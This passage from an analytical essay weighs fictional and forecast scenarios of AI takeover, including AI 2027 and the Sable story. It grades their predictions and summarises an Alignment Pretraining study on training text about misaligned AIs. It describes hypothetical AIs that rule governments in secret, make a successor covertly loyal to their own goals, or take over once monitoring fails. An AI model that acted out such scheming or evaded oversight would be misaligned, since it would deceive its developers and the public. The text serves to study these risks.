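Tversky and Kahneman also warn that people who judge by scenarios tend to overestimate the chance that a careful plan will succeed, because they can easily imagine it working, while each of the many ways it could fail looks unlikely. Suppose the Omegas face 20 possible mishaps, such as a suspicious tax inspector or a bitter former employee, and each has an independent 5% chance of exposing them. The chance that at least one does is 64%, even though any one of them would seem an unconvincing way to end the story.

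They still thought scenarios had uses, such as stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible. A scenario's probability is also a lower limit on the probability of its outcome. Someone who gives the race ending of *AI 2027* a 1% chance must give at least a 1% chance to an AI takeover of any kind.

### Many routes to the same ending

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that their story about Sable is improbable. They write in *Resources for Part II* that a few plausible choices by a writer are enough to make a particular path very unlikely. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, they say they chose the story because it was plausible and easy to write. They expect the real future to be full of odd details that would make a story harder to believe, much as people in 1925 would have struggled to believe a description of social media and obesity.

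Their reply to the conjunction argument is that many different routes lead to the same ending, so it can be possible to predict the ending without predicting the route. Suppose there are three independent routes, each with eight steps, and each step has an 80% chance of succeeding. Each route then has an 83.2% chance of failing, and the chance that all three fail is 0.832 cubed, or about 58%. That leaves about a 42% chance that at least one succeeds.

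The combined probability is lower when routes share steps. If the three routes have one step in common, it falls only to 41%, but if they have four in common, it falls to 33%. It also can't exceed the probability of a step that every route shares, however many routes there are. If an AI can take over only when monitoring fails, and monitoring has a 30% chance of failing, the combined probability can't exceed 30%. The scenarios written since 2025 share at least three conditions: a lead over rivals, monitoring that fails, and leaders who feel unable to wait. Anyone estimating the combined probability has to estimate the probability of those conditions first.

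The reply also supports the case for extinction more than the case for hidden rule. Yudkowsky and Soares list other ways their story could have begun, including a breakthrough in long-term memory and a decade in which AI progress stalls. An AI might go from any of these beginnings to open conquest without advising a minister or owning a newspaper. They treat hidden rule as one of the details that could easily be wrong.

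They invite unpersuaded readers to write an equally detailed story in which things go well, and say that such stories tend to make the AI unrealistically weak or unrealistically easy to align. Writing one helps to find hidden assumptions, but it is a poor way to compare probabilities. A detailed happy story is also unlikely, because many specific events must all happen, and a takeover can fail even if nobody can say in advance what will stop it.

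### Can anyone prove these stories wrong?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object more to the theory behind Sable than to the plot. They run Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate human work, so they have an interest in the answer. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that training gives AIs strange goals that will become visible only once the AIs are powerful, and that today's friendly chatbots are weak evidence either way. Barnett and colleagues reply that a theory that makes no testable predictions about earlier systems is "functionally unfalsifiable". A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

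A story about a hidden ruler is especially open to this objection, because an uneventful year fits it. How much such a year should count against the story depends on how likely the ruler is to slip up. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI already steers some government, and that if one does, people have a 20% chance of discovering it within a year. If nobody discovers anything that year, the estimate should fall from 10% to about 8%. But if the AI would never leave any traces, watching for them could not test the story, and the estimate should stay at 10% however many years pass.

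Agent-4 is closer to the first case, because its developers find suspicious results before it gains any political power. Companies can look for such results now. Sable is close to the second case, since its makers never suspect it.

Barnett and colleagues expect advanced AIs to be controllable partly because language models have become much more obedient over successive versions, but Bostrom's patient AI would look obedient too. They also predict that AIs will pass through a long middle period in which they can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and that developers will be able to fix what goes wrong. The break-in at Hugging Face eight months later, which people noticed within days, looks like an early example.

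Yudkowsky and Soares say that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of their book, and that the story of Sable only illustrates them. Yudkowsky had already argued against treating fiction as evidence in his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. People kept answering his arguments about AI by mentioning *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, as if the films recorded real events. He once made the same mistake. When someone used a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain implants, Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he too was treating fiction as evidence.

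He thought the worst effect of relying on other people's stories was that people stop using their own imagination. He also complained that novelists can't use probabilities. A forecaster can give three outcomes 30%, 20% and 50%, but a novelist has to pick one. Novelists also choose events that people will enjoy reading about. A bank closing the Omegas' account in their first week might have been just as likely, but it would have left Tegmark without a story. Ten stories about hidden rule therefore show what ten writers found interesting, and a reader can't count them as ten pieces of evidence.

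### How well has AI 2027 done so far?

*AI 2027* argues that detail makes up for some of this because other people can check it. It gives many numbers and dates so that the scenario can later be compared with events and the forecasts adjusted.

Kokotajlo had tried this before, in 2021, with "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year account of the next five years of AI. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and also worked on *AI 2027*, praises it highly in *Introducing AI 2027* but lists some mistakes. For example, Kokotajlo expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, and it did so in 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't come, which is the mistake most relevant to hidden rule. A comment on Second Thoughts quotes an *AI 2027* co-author as saying that AI propaganda hadn't been as effective as feared.

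In February 2026, Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the newer scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. The table shows some of the predictions they checked.

| Prediction for 2025 | In *AI 2027* | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
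| Month when a leading company was worth $500 billion | June | October |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65% depends partly on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the predictions. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so they averaged categories instead of individual predictions. Counting every prediction separately gave a median of 84%. The grade was also low partly because they had changed their minds about how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025. When they wrote the scenario, they hadn't seen a trial by METR in which programmers took longer to finish tasks when they used AI tools. In a later reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said this change arguably made the grade unfairly harsh.

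At 65% of the predicted pace, the rise from fully automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, rather than happening within 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, which moved the estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By July 2026 they put the pace nearer 75%. One of the graders had already commented on Second Thoughts that revenue was further ahead of the scenario than in February and that valuations had roughly caught up with it. The group reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, that its own timelines had shortened slightly.

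Outsiders who checked parts of the scenario have disagreed about how well it is holding up. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) reached the conclusion in its title in July 2025, only three and a half months after the scenario appeared. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) was more favourable that autumn, partly because it credited Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 with 80% on the programming test. Lifland and Kokotajlo were stricter in grading their own scenario and counted 74.5%. The higher figure probably comes from runs in which the model made several attempts and submitted the best.

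Other forecasters made similar mistakes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of predictions for that year, though the AI Futures Project helped write it. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, respondents expected a score of 88% on the programming test by the end of 2025, when the best model reached 81%, and underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

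All of this tests how fast AI is progressing, not the politics of *AI 2027*. The leaked memo, the committee and the advisers in every office appear in late 2027 in the story, so nobody can grade them yet. The writers could predict revenue by extending a line on a graph, but they had to rely on exercises and judgement to predict how a cabinet would behave. Even perfect predictions for 2025 would therefore be little evidence of whether senators would take an AI's advice.

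Claims about the AIs' goals are just as hard to grade. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* noted that nobody can grade "the model was aligned" as true or false until something goes seriously wrong.

The lead between companies is the graded item most relevant to hidden rule. Kastner's chief executive needs a commanding lead, so his plan is harder if the best American companies are at most two months apart, unless progress becomes very fast.

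### What do politicians take from such stories?

A story can affect events whether or not it is likely. The best-documented case, which is older than any of these scenarios, began in June 1983, when Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan asked his most senior general whether this could really happen. The general told him a week later that the problem was much worse than he thought. Fifteen months after seeing the film, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

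This is roughly the use that Tversky and Kahneman recommended. The film raised a possibility, and experts then investigated real computers without anyone having to treat the plot as a forecast.

Joe Biden's case is less clear. In 2023 his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI that falsifies digital information, and that the film had given him more to worry about. Biden signed an order on AI safety that autumn, but Reed made clear that Biden had been concerned about AI before he saw the film.

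In May 2025, within weeks of *AI 2027*'s publication, Vice-President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of the New York Times that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. The president in *AI 2027*'s race ending continues AI development for much the same reason.

That doesn't show that the scenario changed Vance's mind. He had already argued against heavy AI regulation in a Paris speech in February, two months before the scenario came out. A reader who already fears China can find support for that fear in *AI 2027*, where DeepCent is only months behind, even though the writers meant the race as a warning.

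### Do AIs learn from stories about hostile AI?

AI companies train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet, including stories and research about AIs that turn against people. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, raises the possibility of a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a model might learn that powerful AIs tend to be misaligned and then act accordingly. The researchers suggest removing "AI doom" text from the training data, though this could make the model less capable.

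Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training small language models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and learned from about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The models differed in what they read about AI:

- The first model got ordinary web text.
- For the second, the researchers used a list of words and phrases to remove most discussion of AI, including fictional villains such as HAL 9000.
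- For the third, they added artificial documents in which AIs behave badly, amounting to about 1% of the text.
- For the fourth, they added the same amount about AIs that behave well.

The added documents included news articles, research papers, science fiction and film plots.

Tice and colleagues then gave the models questions with two possible answers, one of them misaligned. In one question, based on *AI 2027*, the model was in Agent-4's position and had to choose whether to make its successor loyal to its developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own.

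The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer. The researchers had written documents about the situations in the first set of questions but not about those in the second.

| Training text | Situations covered by the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AIs added | 9% | 6% |

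Adding text about bad AIs raised the share of misaligned answers by only six points on the first set, from 45% to 51%, and not at all on the second. A model that answered at random would choose the misaligned option half the time, so both figures could come from models with hardly any preference. The added text had about as many words as 50,000 novels, so one more story about a scheming AI probably makes no measurable difference.

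Removing text had a larger effect, but that doesn't show that stories caused the misaligned answers. The researchers removed nearly everything about AI, including technical research and ordinary news. Their second model may have chosen fewer misaligned answers because it knew less about the situations in the questions.

The result for good AIs is much stronger and held up on the second set. It also persisted after post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. When the researchers told the post-trained models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about good AIs chose the misaligned answer 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary one. The model trained on text about bad AIs also did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because post-training can more easily correct behaviour that a model has already learned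 to recognise.

These models were far smaller than the ones companies sell, and they were tested on choosing answers, which is very different from running a secret campaign in Washington. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be chance. Their method also failed to prevent a known problem in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly more generally.

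Still, the results favour adding good examples over removing bad ones. Many of the helpful documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it. Companies might not need to restart pretraining to use these documents, since adding them only near the end gave most of the benefit. The models trained on them scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on general ability tests.

Tice and colleagues would still consider removing some material. A detailed account of how developers monitor an AI's reasoning could help a model work out when somebody is watching, even if the account is meant as a warning.
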